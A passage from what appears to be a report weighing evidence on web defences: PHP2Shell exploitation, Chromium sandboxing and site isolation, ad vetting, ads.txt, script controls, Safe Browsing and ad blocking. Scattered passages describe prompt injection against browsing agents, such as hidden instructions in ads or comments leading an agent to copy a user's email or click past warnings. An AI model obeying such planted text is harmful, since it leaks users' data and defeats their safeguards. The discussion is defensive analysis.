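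The PHP project fixed only version 8.2 and later. A researcher Greig quotes thought that roughly half of all PHP sites ran older versions. If that is right, about a third of all websites had no official fix, and many of their owners were probably not paying attention.

Early reports of successful attacks were unreliable. Amazon found an attempt from 17 October, four days before the fix, but Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, wrote on 23 October that dozens of experts knew of no attempt that had worked. By then the security company Sophos had reported a successful attack and withdrawn the report. Two days later, the research group Unit 42 withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. It had seen a real attack on a vulnerable PHP application but could not confirm that the attackers got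 in through these flaws.

Better evidence came from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one group of decoys and sensors had received more than 50,000 attempts by 26 October. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys configured to make the attack easy. This showed that the technique could work, but not that it would work on an ordinary website. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the same day.

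By 29 October, the monitoring company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, reported 24 compromised firewalls, which control traffic into a private network and can also run PHP. The attackers, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Palo Alto Networks made the firewalls (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*). None of these reports describes an attack on a website's visitors.

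It's hard to say how close PHP2Shell came to causing mass attacks. Most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, and experts expected that attackers would have to adapt them to each target. That might have prevented mass attacks even if nobody had rushed to install the fix. But the head of Trail of Bits said the company had built an exploit that worked on standard server configurations under load, which it did not release. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. By then, Arghire (2026) had reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a related flaw had reopened the same attack path.

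### Which attacks become case reports

One well-documented case is enough to show that a buyer can impersonate a known advertiser or that a trusted script can change owners, but case reports can't show how often either happens. Confiant found 28 fake agencies that succeeded, but there is no count of those that ad platforms turned away or that nobody noticed.

Reported attacks also tend to be the ones that leave signs. Readers of the Times saw a pop-up, Fox-IT had infected computers to examine, and owners of sites using Polyfill noticed strange behaviour. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction to copy an email might leave no malware on the computer and still give its user a good summary of the page. A low number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

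## Tests of browser sandboxing and site isolation

The exploit kit in the Yahoo attack used flaws in Java to install other programs. This worked because a hijacked plugin could do almost anything the user could. Most browsers in 2008 had the same weakness. An attacker who took over the part of Firefox or Safari that displays pages could usually read the user's files and install malware. Internet Explorer on Windows Vista could stop the attacker from installing malware, but not from reading files.

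Google released Chrome that year with a different design. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes how Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, split the browser in two. A privileged browser process acts for the user. It stores passwords, browsing history and cookies (the small records that keep people logged in to websites), and handles the disk and the network. Rendering processes do the riskier work of turning a site's code into a picture of the page. Each one runs in a sandbox where Windows blocks nearly all its requests, so it must get whatever it needs through the browser process.

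The browser process avoids interpreting complex web content. To show a site's icon, for example, it downloads the image, passes it to a rendering process for decoding and gets back a plain grid of pixels. An image that exploits a flaw in the decoder therefore takes over only a sandboxed process. When someone uploads a photo, the browser process opens the file chooser itself and gives the rendering process only the file the person picks. This is close to the capabilities Hardy recommended, because choosing the file also grants permission to use it.

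Barth and his co-authors assumed an attacker who owns a web address that is not yet on any blocklist, can get people to visit it, and knows of an unpatched flaw that lets a page run any code on the visitor's machine. They put the cost of the address at about $5, and in an earlier study they had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. The sandbox was meant to stop such an attacker from installing lasting malware, reading files or recording what the user typed into other programs, but not to stop phishing or protect one website from another.

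### Where 54 serious flaws would have been

Chromium was too new to have its own history of security flaws, so the researchers tested its design against flaws in other browsers. They collected the 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008, and worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium. They placed 87 in the rendering process. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70.4%) would have been in the rendering process, which is the basis for the claim that the sandbox would contain about 70% of the most serious flaws.

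Of the other 16, 11 would have been in the browser process. The researchers could not place the remaining five, four of which involved ActiveX, Internet Explorer's plugin technology. Excluding those five raises the share to 78%. The share also varies by browser, from 60% for Internet Explorer to 79% for Firefox, so 70% is a rough figure.

More sandboxing would not have helped much with the 11 flaws in the browser process. Eight of them arose because the browser sent requests to the operating system with badly checked input, and some part of any browser has to send such requests.

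Barth and colleagues acknowledge that the number of flaws is an imperfect measure of security. One entry in Firefox's records could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs, and makers of closed-source browsers did not have to publish flaws their own staff found.

Even better records from the three older browsers could not have included escapes from Chromium's sandbox, because those browsers did not have it. The count shows which known flaws the design would have contained, but not how many flaws the new boundary would have or how hard attackers would look for them. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that an AI system found a flaw, in Chrome's code for more than 13 years, through which a hijacked rendering process could trick the browser into reading local files.

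The sandbox also had one unplanned test before Chrome's first public release. The developers learned that the library they used to read XML, a format for structured data, let a page pull in content from other addresses. When they tried this, the browser process blocked access to files on the disk but fetched content from other websites, so the sandbox protected the computer, as intended, but left the websites exposed.

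### Plugins and updates

Plugins were the largest hole in the 2008 design because they ran outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions. Flash used the webcam and wrote to the disk to update itself, and people needed it for sites such as YouTube. Reis, Barth and Pizano wrote a year later in *Browser Security* that Chrome relied on plugin makers to keep their plugins secure. The original sandbox would therefore not have stopped an attack on Java like the one that came through Yahoo's ads. The 70% figure doesn't reflect this because the researchers counted flaws in browsers, not in Java or Flash.

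The industry eventually removed the plugins. Google, Oracle and Adobe announced their plans between 2014 and 2017, and by 2019 Java applets and Flash were disappearing from the web. *SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a decade of reports of memory errors in Chrome and Firefox and found that those involving images, fonts, Flash and similar files fell from 68 in 2016 to fewer than ten per year after 2018. The paper attributes this to Flash's retirement and better automated testing, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Removing a plugin has an advantage over sandboxing it because removal also deals with flaws nobody has found. It probably contributed to the later decline of exploit kits too.

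Automatic updates addressed a different problem. Many people kept using browsers with flaws that the makers had already fixed. Chrome checked for a new version every five hours, installed it alongside the old one and switched to it the next time the user started the browser. Google first offered each update to a fraction of users in case it broke something. In a comparison based on Google's logs, Chrome updated the vast majority of its users faster than the other browsers did. The comparison left out Internet Explorer, which did not report its minor version numbers, and did not measure how many infections the faster updates prevented.

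Updating a browser helps against attackers who rely on known flaws, as exploit kits did, but not against those who have a flaw that the browser's maker doesn't know about. Fixes for Chromium have typically taken weeks to reach users, and because its code is public, attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw in the meantime. In July 2026 Google said it was moving to a major release every two weeks with weekly security updates, and was testing two security updates a week. Google spends a day or two preparing a fix for release, but users can take longer than that to restart Chrome once the fix is out, so Google is working on ways to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

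### Why one website could still rob another

Many people keep their most valuable data on websites, not on their own disks. If a malicious ad had taken over the process displaying news.example in 2009, the sandbox would have kept the attacker away from the reader's files. But the attacker could still have obtained the cookies for the reader's bank by requesting them from the browser process.

The browser process allowed this because it did not distinguish between one website's rendering process and another's. Pages routinely load images and scripts from other sites, and those requests can include the other sites' cookies, so every rendering process had access to every site's cookies. Chrome usually gave separate tabs separate processes, but an iframe normally shared a process with the page around it. That process enforced the same-origin policy between the page and the iframe, so an attacker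 who controlled it could ignore the policy.

In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) set out to protect websites from two kinds of attacker. One, the renderer exploit attacker, has found a flaw in the rendering process and may be able to run any code inside it. This attacker can read everything in the process's memory and lie to the browser process, for example by claiming to be a bank's website to get its cookies.

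A memory disclosure attacker can read the process's memory but can't run arbitrary code or send false messages to the browser process. Such attacks became a practical concern with the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in computer processors. To save time, a processor starts on work before checking whether the work is needed or allowed. If it isn't, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces. A script can detect these by timing later operations and use them to work out data it has no permission to read. The attack doesn't require a bug in the browser, so browser makers can't fix it with an ordinary patch.

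### One process for each site

Site isolation defends against both attackers by keeping other sites' data out of the rendering process. Each rendering process may hold documents from only one site, defined as a scheme plus a registered domain name. Pages at sport.news.example and money.news.example have different origins but belong to the same site, so they can share a process. Isolating every origin would have been stricter, but up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets pages change their origin while running, and many of those pages would have broken.

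The hardest part of site isolation was moving iframes from other sites into their own processes. Chrome's developers had built features such as printing, screen reader support and searching within a page assuming that one process held the whole page. Now the browser process has to combine the pieces without revealing one site's content to another. Each rendering process keeps a placeholder for any frame that runs in another process, and messages between frames go through the browser process.

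Separate processes alone would not have protected one site's data from another. A hostile page can request a bank's account page as if it were an image. The browser can't display the response as an image, but the account details would still enter the hostile page's process, where an attacker could read them from memory. Chrome therefore blocks responses to such requests when they come from another site and contain a web page or data in JSON or XML format.

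Websites often mislabel files, so the filter checks the beginning of a file before blocking it. Blocking by label alone would have stopped 20% of responses, many of them legitimate scripts, but with this check the filter stops less than 1%.

In the last step, the browser process records which site each rendering process belongs to and blocks its access to any other site's cookies, passwords or permissions, even if its requests misstate its site. A healthy rendering process would not request another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of an attack and shut the rendering process down.

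### What it cost and how well it worked

Google's site isolation project took five years. About 350 people contributed, and they added or changed almost 450,000 lines of code. To measure the effect on speed and memory, Google compared equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without site isolation for two weeks in October 2018. Chrome used 9 to 13% more memory with site isolation. The number of rendering processes rose by about half, but each process was smaller, and tabs showing the same site could share one.

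With site isolation, the first content of a page appeared less than 2.25% later. Going back to a previous page slowed down more, by 28% for the fastest quarter of such loads, though only from 177 to 227 milliseconds. Memory use could rise much more on single pages. One gaming site with many embedded frames needed ten processes and 89% more memory when it was the only page open.

The evidence for site isolation's security benefit is weaker than the evidence for its overhead. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let an attacker get around the same-origin policy and read another site's pages. Site isolation would have blocked these by design, apart from its stated gaps. Like the 2008 count, this one is limited because it applies a new design to flaws that people found under the old one.

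Google received nine reports of such bugs in Chrome in the six months before site isolation reached all desktop users in mid-2018, and two in the six months after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 15. The drop may also be partly due to bug hunters losing interest, although Google kept accepting the reports because phones did not yet have site isolation.

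Some attention moved to what site isolation did not cover. In the same period, Google saw 14 bugs that exposed images or media from other sites and five that leaked information between processes through timing. Researchers also found ways to make two sites share a process despite site isolation.

The stated gaps matter a good deal when a page is full of other companies' content. The hostile Polyfill script and the ads that Adalytics found in unrestricted frames would have run in the same process as the rest of the page.

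An ad in a properly separated iframe gets its own process, but an image that a news site loads directly from an advertiser does not. *Site Isolation* leaves images and media unprotected, and *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) points out that the browser decodes them in the process of the site that embeds them. A flaw in the decoding code could give an attacker control of the news site's process. The 2020 paper proposes confining each decoding library separately.

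Chrome's enforcement also had gaps. In 2019 it still enforced the restrictions of the iframe's sandbox attribute in the rendering process, so an attacker who had taken over that process could ignore them. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that on Android, Chrome isolated only sites that people log in to, and only on devices with at least two gigabytes of memory. The design also assumes that the operating system keeps processes apart. Reis and his co-authors left attacks on the operating system itself to operating system and processor makers.

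### Memory errors and the limits of containment

Sandboxing and site isolation are both designed on the assumption that the rendering process will have flaws. Chromium's *Memory safety* attributes about 70% of 912 serious security bugs in released versions of Chrome since 2015 to memory errors. The similar figure from 2008 described where in the browser bugs would have been, not what caused them.

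Most of Chrome's code is C++, a language that lets a program use the wrong part of the computer's memory by mistake. About half the memory errors were use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses a piece of memory after giving it up. If an attacker has put data there in the meantime, the program may act on it.

The Chromium developers also concluded that they were "reaching the limits of sandboxing and site isolation". Every extra process uses memory, and on phones this forces other apps to close. Some processes also still served many sites at once, including the network service, which the developers described as "parsing very complex inputs from any maniac on the network". Giving each site its own network service would have multiplied the number of processes, so the developers decided that preventing memory errors would take fewer resources than continuing to contain them.

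Chrome's best-known measure against memory errors is MiraclePtr, which prevents freed memory from being reused while any part of the program might still refer to it. Google (2021) hoped it would eliminate more than half of the use-after-free bugs in the browser process. Zheng and colleagues found that reports of memory errors in the part of Chrome that handles clicks and other user actions fell from 112 in 2022, when Google introduced MiraclePtr, to 47 in 2023, 22 in 2024 and 7 in 2025. About 90% of the errors in this part had been use-after-free bugs.

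That is a much larger change than the one after site isolation, and its timing fits. But the fall is in security reports rather than in mistakes, because the faulty code is often still there and a bug that MiraclePtr makes harmless no longer counts as a security flaw. Google's *MiraclePtr* (2024) says that Chrome also lowered the official severity of the bugs that MiraclePtr covers. MiraclePtr does not cover everything. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported on an update that fixed a dozen use-after-free bugs, three of them critical.

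Google expects measures like this, which check for mistakes while the browser runs, to bring diminishing returns within a few years. Its longer-term plan is to move code to Rust, a language that catches most such mistakes before the program runs, but the vast majority of Chromium is still in C++. According to *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026), the first pieces to move include the code the browser process uses to track what each rendering process may access. The same update describes sandboxing of the network service on Windows as still an experiment.

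AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) reported 230 security fixes in version 153. In November, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (Arntz, 2026) reported 204 in version 158, six of them for critical flaws. Many of these bugs must have been there for years, so the increase doesn't mean that Chrome suddenly became less safe. It does suggest that the 54 flaws in the 2008 study were a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of the flaws in those browsers.

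### How the flaws moved

Research by Zheng and colleagues gives some idea of what the 2008 count could not predict. Of 2,233 memory errors reported between 2016 and 2025, 1,299 (58%) were in low-privilege processes such as the one that renders pages. The rest were in higher-privilege processes or the operating system. Reports of errors in how processes handle each other's messages, which an attacker can use to escape the sandbox, rose from 3 in 2016 to a peak of 93 in 2023.

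The 58% covers different browsers and only memory errors, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70% from 2008. The rise in message-handling errors is what one would expect if attackers who took over a rendering process now needed a second flaw to get further. However, people reported most of these bugs before anyone used them in an attack, and researchers report more bugs in the areas they study more closely. For example, more than half of the decade's bugs in code for 3D graphics programs were reported in 2024, mostly because one academic team had built new tools for testing that code.

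Both boundaries still have flaws. In July 2026, ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12726-1* (2026) listed one Chrome bug that could let an attacker escape the sandbox and another that let one bypass site isolation. An attacker could use either bug only after taking over the rendering process, so the boundaries had at least made the attack harder. Attackers still sometimes succeed. In November, Google patched a Chrome flaw that someone was already exploiting, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Patches Exploited Chrome Zero-Day* (2026).

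A more direct way to test a boundary is to assume the attacker has already reached it. Bars and Schloegel (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, did this for a newer sandbox inside Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs websites' scripts. They assumed an attacker with full control of the memory inside the sandbox. Their tool altered data as the trusted code outside read it, then checked for memory errors in that code. They found 19 bugs that would let an attacker out. Such a test can't prove that no other bugs exist, but it looks for flaws in the new boundary, which a count of old flaws cannot do.

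### The user's side of the boundary

Both designs treat the user as trustworthy. Clicks and key presses go to the privileged browser process, and choosing a file counts as permission to upload it. Browser makers know that a scam page can trick someone into a few clicks. But they classify a problem as an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw if an attack depends on a long or implausible series of user actions, according to Zheng and colleagues.

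Browser makers have set aside some bugs because exploiting them requires a series of actions that hardly anyone would complete. That is reasonable when a person is doing the clicking, but a hijacked browsing agent could carry out the whole series, so some of these bugs may deserve another look. If the agent can operate the file chooser, it can also grant the permission that was supposed to come from the user.

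Site isolation also does not stop a hijacked agent from carrying data from one site to another, because the two sites can stay in separate processes while the agent does so. Limits on which origins an agent may reach would put a boundary around the agent itself. To test such a boundary as Bars and Schloegel tested theirs, researchers would assume that the attacker already chooses the agent's every click and keystroke, then check which accounts and files the agent could still reach.

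## Evidence on ad vetting, blocklists and limits on third-party code

Sandboxing and site isolation limit the damage once hostile code is running. Ad networks, websites and browser makers have also tried to keep such code from reaching visitors, mostly by judging an ad, a script or a web address, or the company that supplied it. This screening can protect browsing agents from hostile ads too, but only if someone judges the ads correctly, and attackers work hard to prevent that.

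### How an ad network reviews ads

Google, which runs one of the largest ad exchanges, first checks the advertiser. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* reports that 98% of the ads people saw in Australia in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity the company had verified. Software then examines the ad together with signals such as the age of the account and patterns in the campaign. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most ads of one type, the responsive search ad, at the moment of submission, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. (Gemini is Google's AI model.)

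Review continues after approval because an ad can change, as the fake Vonage ads did. Google's *Prevent malware in ad content* says the company regularly scans all ads, and a buyer whose ad contains malware faces a suspension of at least three months. Google also acts on user reports of malicious ads that its checks miss.

Cloaking weakens both the first scan and later ones, since a scanner that the attacker recognises gets the harmless version every time. Confiant's *MAQ 2025 Midyear Index* (2025) named cloaking as the fastest-rising threat in advertising, ahead of forced redirects. Identity checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the ad shows. They would probably have made Zirconium's 28 invented agencies harder to set up, but they establish only that an advertiser exists, not that it is honest. A language model that reviews ads can also be attacked with hidden text.

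Resale also makes ads harder to vet, because when another network wins an auction, the first network has no finished ad to examine and has to rely on the second network's review. Google forbids its buyers to resell space to companies it has not certified, but that rule applies only to Google's own buyers. The long resale chains that Zarras and colleagues traced ended among much less careful networks.

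### What 8.3 billion blocked ads can't show

The latest enforcement figures, from Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, show that the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts that year. Scams accounted for 602 million of the ads and 4 million of the accounts. Many of the others broke rules such as those on trademarks, gambling or alcohol. The breakdown does not list ads that carried malware separately.

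In 2024, Google removed 5.1 billion ads and suspended 39.2 million accounts, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Over the next year, the number of ads removed rose by about 63%, while the number of accounts suspended fell by more than a third. It's hard to conclude anything about safety from these changes. The rise in removals could mean that attackers tried more often, that Google detected more of their attempts, or that the same people kept resubmitting the same ads. Suspensions may have fallen partly because Google made fewer mistakes, as it says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80%.

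The report also says that Google stopped over 99% of these ads before anyone saw them. That is a share of the ads Google caught, but the company's blog post describes it as a share of "policy-violating ads", which makes it sound like a share of all the bad ads submitted. Suppose advertisers submit 1,000 bad ads and Google catches 800 of them, 795 before they run. Google could truthfully report a rate of 99.4%, although the other 200 ran unnoticed. Even among the ads Google caught, up to 83 million could have run before Google removed them.

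Estimating what ad review misses requires examining ads that have already passed it. Confiant does this on publishers' sites. Its *MAQ Index* (2026) covers more than a trillion ad views in 2025 and rates one in 133 as "dangerous or highly disruptive". "Highly disruptive" covers ads that play sound automatically or slow the page down, so the figure is a poor measure of attacks.

The trend is also unclear. Confiant reported one in 90 for 2024 and one in 78 in its midyear edition for 2025. The apparent improvement by the end of 2025 could be because Confiant started counting quality problems more strictly. Security violations alone averaged 0.21% of ad views in 2024, or about one in 480. Confiant says this rate reached a record in 2025, but it also added new kinds of threat to the count that year, which may explain some of the rise.

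Comparing platforms is more useful because the same definitions apply to all of them. Confiant looked at 13 platforms that sell ad space for publishers and together handle most automated ad sales. The worst had a security violation rate 300 times that of the best. Confiant attributes the gap to how strictly each platform filters its ads, but it sells filtering, so it has an interest in that explanation. Attackers may also prefer some platforms for their prices or audiences. Still, a gap that large is decent evidence that vetting matters, and Zarras and colleagues also found wide differences between networks in 2014.

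### Public lists of who may sell ad space

The advertising industry has also tried to make the chain of ad sales easier to check. In May 2017, the trade body IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt to combat domain spoofing, in which a seller offers space on a famous site but shows the ad on a cheap site or doesn't show it at all.

A newspaper using the standard publishes a file at news.example/ads.txt. Each line names an exchange that may sell the newspaper's ad space, gives the account number for those sales, and shows whether the newspaper controls the account or has authorised a reseller. The exchange publishes its own file, sellers.json, which lists the companies it pays for ad space. A buyer can check that everyone in the chain had permission to sell by comparing the two files and following the sellers.json files of any resellers in between.

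These two files protect the advertiser's money. They don't cover the buyer's end of the chain, where malicious ads come from. At best, they could help visitors indirectly by pushing disreputable resellers out of the market. IAB Europe describes two later standards, buyers.json and DemandChain Object, that would help publishers trace a malicious ad to whoever bought the space.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues) followed the 100,000 most popular websites from January 2018 to April 2019. By the end, 20% of all the sites had an ads.txt file, as did 62% of those that sold ad space by auction. Google had given publishers a strong reason to adopt the standard when it announced that, by December 2018, buyers on its exchange would by default purchase only ad space they could verify through ads.txt.

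Compliance also improved. The share of publishers whose observed sales all went through authorised sellers rose from 46% in April 2018 to 77% a year later. Unauthorised sales tended to happen about one step further along the chain than authorised ones, so the rules worked least well where less reputable companies were bidding.

The researchers could not measure whether any of this reduced fraud. They tried to become publishers to test whether exchanges would refuse unauthorised sales, but every exchange they contacted wanted a site with millions of monthly visitors.

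The files that do exist are also often inaccurate. In *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022) compared 251 misinformation sites with 251 other sites of similar popularity. They found that 83% of the misinformation sites and 65% of the others listed account numbers that did not appear in the exchange's own records. The researchers call these numbers fabricated, but some are probably mistakes, given how many typing errors Bashir and colleagues found in such files.

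Vekaria and colleagues also found 79,000 account numbers that more than one popular site had listed. On average 70 sites shared a number, and in one case nearly 9,000 did. Sharing is normal when one company owns all the sites. When unrelated sites share a number, which the industry calls dark pooling, a buyer can't tell which of them will show the ad. A shared number doesn't prove that the sites sell space together, because a site can list any number in its own file. The researchers therefore examined live advertising traffic from misinformation sites and confirmed that these sites were using 297 such pools on 38 exchanges.

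Pixalate's *Programmatic Ad Seller Misrepresentation on Web Q1 2025* (2025) estimates that unauthorised sellers still accounted for 13% of ad views sold on the open web in early 2025. Pixalate sells fraud detection. Its figure counts ad views, so it isn't comparable with the share of compliant publishers in 2019.

### Frames that limit what an ad can do

A website can restrict an ad without deciding whether it is malicious, by putting it in a sandboxed iframe. Publishers have been reluctant to do this because a full sandbox also breaks features that advertisers pay for, such as resizing the ad or measuring whether it was visible. In 2014, the IAB released SafeFrame, a standard container that isolates an ad from the page but still supports these features.

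In February 2021, Adalytics found unprotected ad frames on more than 70% of the sites it examined, though this is one organisation's measurement on a single date. The figure may overstate the problem, because Adalytics counted a site as unprotected if even one Google ad loaded without a sandbox or SafeFrame. It may also understate it, because Adalytics accepted any frame with a sandbox attribute, even if the site had switched every permission back on. Adalytics also suspected that many of the 390 sites that passed did not enforce the protection everywhere. The New York Times, which had carried the fake Vonage ads in 2009, was one publisher that forced all its Google ads into SafeFrames.

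HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, covers iframes of all kinds and also suggests partial use. It reports that use of the sandbox attribute rose from 20.0% to 22.7% in a year. About 98.5% of the sandboxed frames on mobile pages had permission to run scripts. An ad in such a frame could still try to exploit a flaw in the browser, but it usually can't redirect the whole tab.

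That should reduce forced redirects, but there is little data on whether it does. Adalytics quotes an executive at CafeMedia, which manages advertising for publishers, saying that sites without SafeFrames deal with more of these redirects. He was probably in a position to know, but his company already used SafeFrames for most of its ads, so he had a reason to defend that choice.

Even a perfectly contained ad could still address an agent that receives the text inside iframes.

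### Controls on third-party scripts

One of the two main ways websites restrict scripts is a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a site sends with a page. The policy can list the sources from which the page may load scripts, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. It can also block code written directly into the page, which would stop a commenter's code even if the newspaper had failed to remove it.

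Most policies don't do this. HTTP Archive found a policy on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier, but the most common uses were forcing encrypted connections and preventing other sites from framing the page. Of the policies that restricted scripts, 92% contained a setting that allows code written into the page. Browsers ignore that setting when the policy also contains certain stricter ones, so the share of weak policies must be somewhat lower than 92%. Restricting scripts is particularly difficult for ad-funded sites, which can't easily list their suppliers in advance if they don't know who will win the ad auction.

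Subresource Integrity checks a script's contents. The site's developer puts a fingerprint of an approved copy in the page, next to the script's address. The browser computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and refuses to run the file if the two differ. In the 2025 survey, 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages used the feature. The survey counted a page even if it protected only one of its scripts, and more than a third of the protected scripts came from a single Google address.

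Neither control would have helped much against the Polyfill attack. Site owners wanted the script, so a list of permitted sources would have included polyfill.io. The script varied by browser even before the sale, so no single fingerprint would have matched it. Subresource Integrity should work very well for libraries that stay the same until a developer deliberately changes them, including against an attacker who wants to use the script to insert text for browsing agents.

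### What Safe Browsing catches, and when

Google Safe Browsing is a blocklist that Chrome, Firefox and Safari use to warn users about dangerous sites. Until 2024, Chrome's standard protection kept a copy of the list on each device and updated it every 30 to 60 minutes. Google had found that the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes, so many sites must have disappeared before the copy included them. In *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, Li and Bawa (2024) announced that Chrome would check addresses against the list on Google's servers as the user visited them, and forecast that this would block 25% more phishing attempts.

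Real-time checks remove the delay in delivering the list, but Google still has to recognise a site before it can list it. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, tested how long that takes. Their AI system investigates websites by reading pages, filling in forms and checking claims elsewhere on the web. In October 2026, they ran it on about 550,000 working sites from a public stream of newly registered security certificates. It flagged 4,054, and they confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams.

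They then opened each scam site in Chrome, with the strongest Safe Browsing setting on, and kept returning for seven days. Chrome warned about 16.3% of the sites when the system first found them and about 33.0% by the end of the week. At the start, Microsoft's SmartScreen and two popular browser extensions had similar results, and all four tools together covered only 27.5% of the sites.

The later figure may overstate what Safe Browsing would have detected on its own, because the researchers reported every site to Google when they found it. Google confirmed that their reports contributed to 83 of the roughly 675 detections that Chrome added during the week. Google may have found the rest itself, or it may have used more of the reports without saying so.

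Chrome's coverage depended heavily on the kind of scam. When the sites were discovered, Chrome warned about 44.1% of those that tried to steal passwords or other login details, but only 7.9% of the others, such as fake shops and investment schemes. For the sites it eventually flagged, the median delay ranged from about 30 hours for fake banks to 142 hours for home improvement scams. Fake shops may be harder to detect because they can look like real ones until the goods fail to arrive, whereas pages that imitate a bank's login form look much like one another.

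More than half of these sites were also still online after a week, compared with Google's average lifetime of under 10 minutes. The two figures probably describe different sets of sites, since attackers can create huge numbers of disposable phishing pages that pull the average down.

Kaur and colleagues studied scams rather than drive-by downloads, so their results don't show how well Safe Browsing detects exploits. But this makes the results more relevant to browsing agents, because a page that misleads an agent through text is more like a fake shop than an exploit kit, in that it has no malicious code for a scanner to detect.

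### Do people heed the warnings?

A blocklist only helps if visitors heed its warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million real warnings using usage data from Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, although security specialists had assumed that most people click through warnings without reading them.

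By contrast, users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's encrypted connection, according to WeLiveSecurity (2013). Akhawe and Felt suggested that users might be ignoring valid warnings, or that Chrome might be showing too many invalid ones. People can reasonably learn to dismiss a warning that often appears on honest sites.

The study recorded what people did in their own browsers, which is better evidence than a laboratory test or a survey. It counted warnings rather than people, so someone who saw many warnings counted many times. It also couldn't establish why the two browsers differed. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered warnings. They note that better designs had since persuaded more people to turn back, but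 that many people still did not understand the warnings.

A browser maker could block flagged pages for browsing agents, with no option to continue. An agent rarely has a good reason to continue past a malware warning, and a hostile page might persuade it to if it had the option.

### Ad blocking

An ad blocker compares each request from a page with a list of known advertising addresses and stops the ones that match. It has a large advantage over ad review and Safe Browsing because it doesn't have to work out whether an ad is malicious. Cloaking therefore doesn't help an attacker if the blocker stops the ad from loading. Adalytics reports that in 2018 the US National Security Agency suggested certain ad blockers as protection against malvertising, and that in 2021 CISA warned that malicious ads were a significant route for attacks.

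An ad blocker protects against only one route, ads, and in Google's 2007 data the other routes accounted for 88% of the exposure. It would not stop attacks placed in readers' comments, and it would stop a compromised script only if the script's address was on its blocklist.

Blocking ads costs publishers income. If Confiant's 2024 rate is about right, blocking 1,000 ads removes about two that violate security rules and 998 that don't, most of which would have earned the site money. Adalytics notes that most publishers can't simply drop outside ad networks, because they depend on the income and can't build their own advertising systems. An individual who blocks ads can ignore that cost, but a browser maker that blocked them for every agent would be deciding for the whole industry.

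### How the measures rank

None of the studies above compared infections or losses with and without a measure, so the ranking below is based on how directly the evidence bears on attacks, not on how much each measure helps. A measure doesn't rank higher for being widely used.

| Measure | Evidence of use | Evidence about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Browser warnings | Standard in major browsers | Visitors turned back at 75 to 90% of malware and phishing warnings (Akhawe and Felt) |
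| 2. Safe Browsing | Chrome, Firefox and Safari | Flagged 16.3% of new scam sites at discovery (Kaur and colleagues) |
| 3. Ad vetting | 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed in 2025 (Google) | A 300-fold gap between platforms, from one vendor (Confiant) |
| 4. Ad blocking | Official advice to use it (Adalytics) | Follows from how it works, but no measured effect |
| 5. Sandboxed ad frames | All checked ads on 29.4% of 1,325 sites in 2021 (Adalytics) | One executive's experience |
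| 6. Script controls | Subresource Integrity on 25.9% of desktop pages, a Content Security Policy on 21.9% of sites (HTTP Archive) | No measured effect |
| 7. ads.txt and sellers.json | 62% of sites selling by auction in 2019 (Bashir and colleagues) | Effect on fraud unknown, and no check on who buys the space |

The first two measures work only in combination. Safe Browsing is the best-supported defence on the list, but it would have stopped only about one visit in eight on the day the scam sites were discovered. This estimate assumes that people heeded warnings in 2026 as often as Chrome users did in 2013, and that they visited all the sites equally often.

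Ad blocking should probably rank higher for browsing agents, because it would remove hostile instructions in ads even if nobody recognised them. Safe Browsing should rank lower, because a blocklist can't include a newspaper's whole site over one hostile comment.

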